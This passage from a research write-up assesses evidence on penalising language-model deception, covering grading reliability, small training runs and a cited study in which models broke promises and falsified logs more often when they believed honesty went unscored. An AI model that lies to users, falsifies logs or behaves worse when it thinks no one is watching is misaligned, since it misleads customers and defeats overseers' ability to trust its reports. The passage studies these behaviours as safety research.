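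The experiment gave harmless and harmful lies the same label, so it does not test a graded penalty. It does show why a developer should measure more than how often a model lies. Under pressure, the version trained on honest-looking conversations lied about as often as before, and an audit of that rate alone would have missed the increase in successful lies elsewhere. A severity-based reward could in principle discourage the more effective lies, but only if the judge's scores reflected the lies' effect on the customer.

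Severity scores may be harder to get right than yes-or-no labels. When the researchers used GPT-5.4-mini, which had failed their validation test, to regrade conversations, the measured lying rate changed by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the measured success rate changed by 18.8 points. GPT-5.1 supplied the training labels and the final evaluation, so the deception-graded results may partly reflect how that model grades.

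The training runs were small, each using two random seeds and adjusting only a small set of added weights. Four of the 34 intervals in the main results table exclude zero, and one or two would be expected to do so by chance. Training with GRPO, which is closer to the reinforcement learning described at the start, lasted only 50 steps and changed the lying rate by about 2 points, well within the uncertainty. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, appeared to lie less after honesty training, but the intervals were too wide to confirm this. The house-selling experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, which penalized growth in the buyer's false beliefs, is better evidence that a graded score can reduce deception.

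A fall in lying during training may also depend on what the model thinks the judge rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) made versions of OpenAI models related to o3 believe either that their grader rewarded honesty or that it rewarded finishing the task. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The difference was small for a version from early in training. The same pattern appeared in a task that involved falsifying logs. A developer who trains with a graded penalty should therefore also test the model when it has reason to believe that nobody is scoring its honesty.
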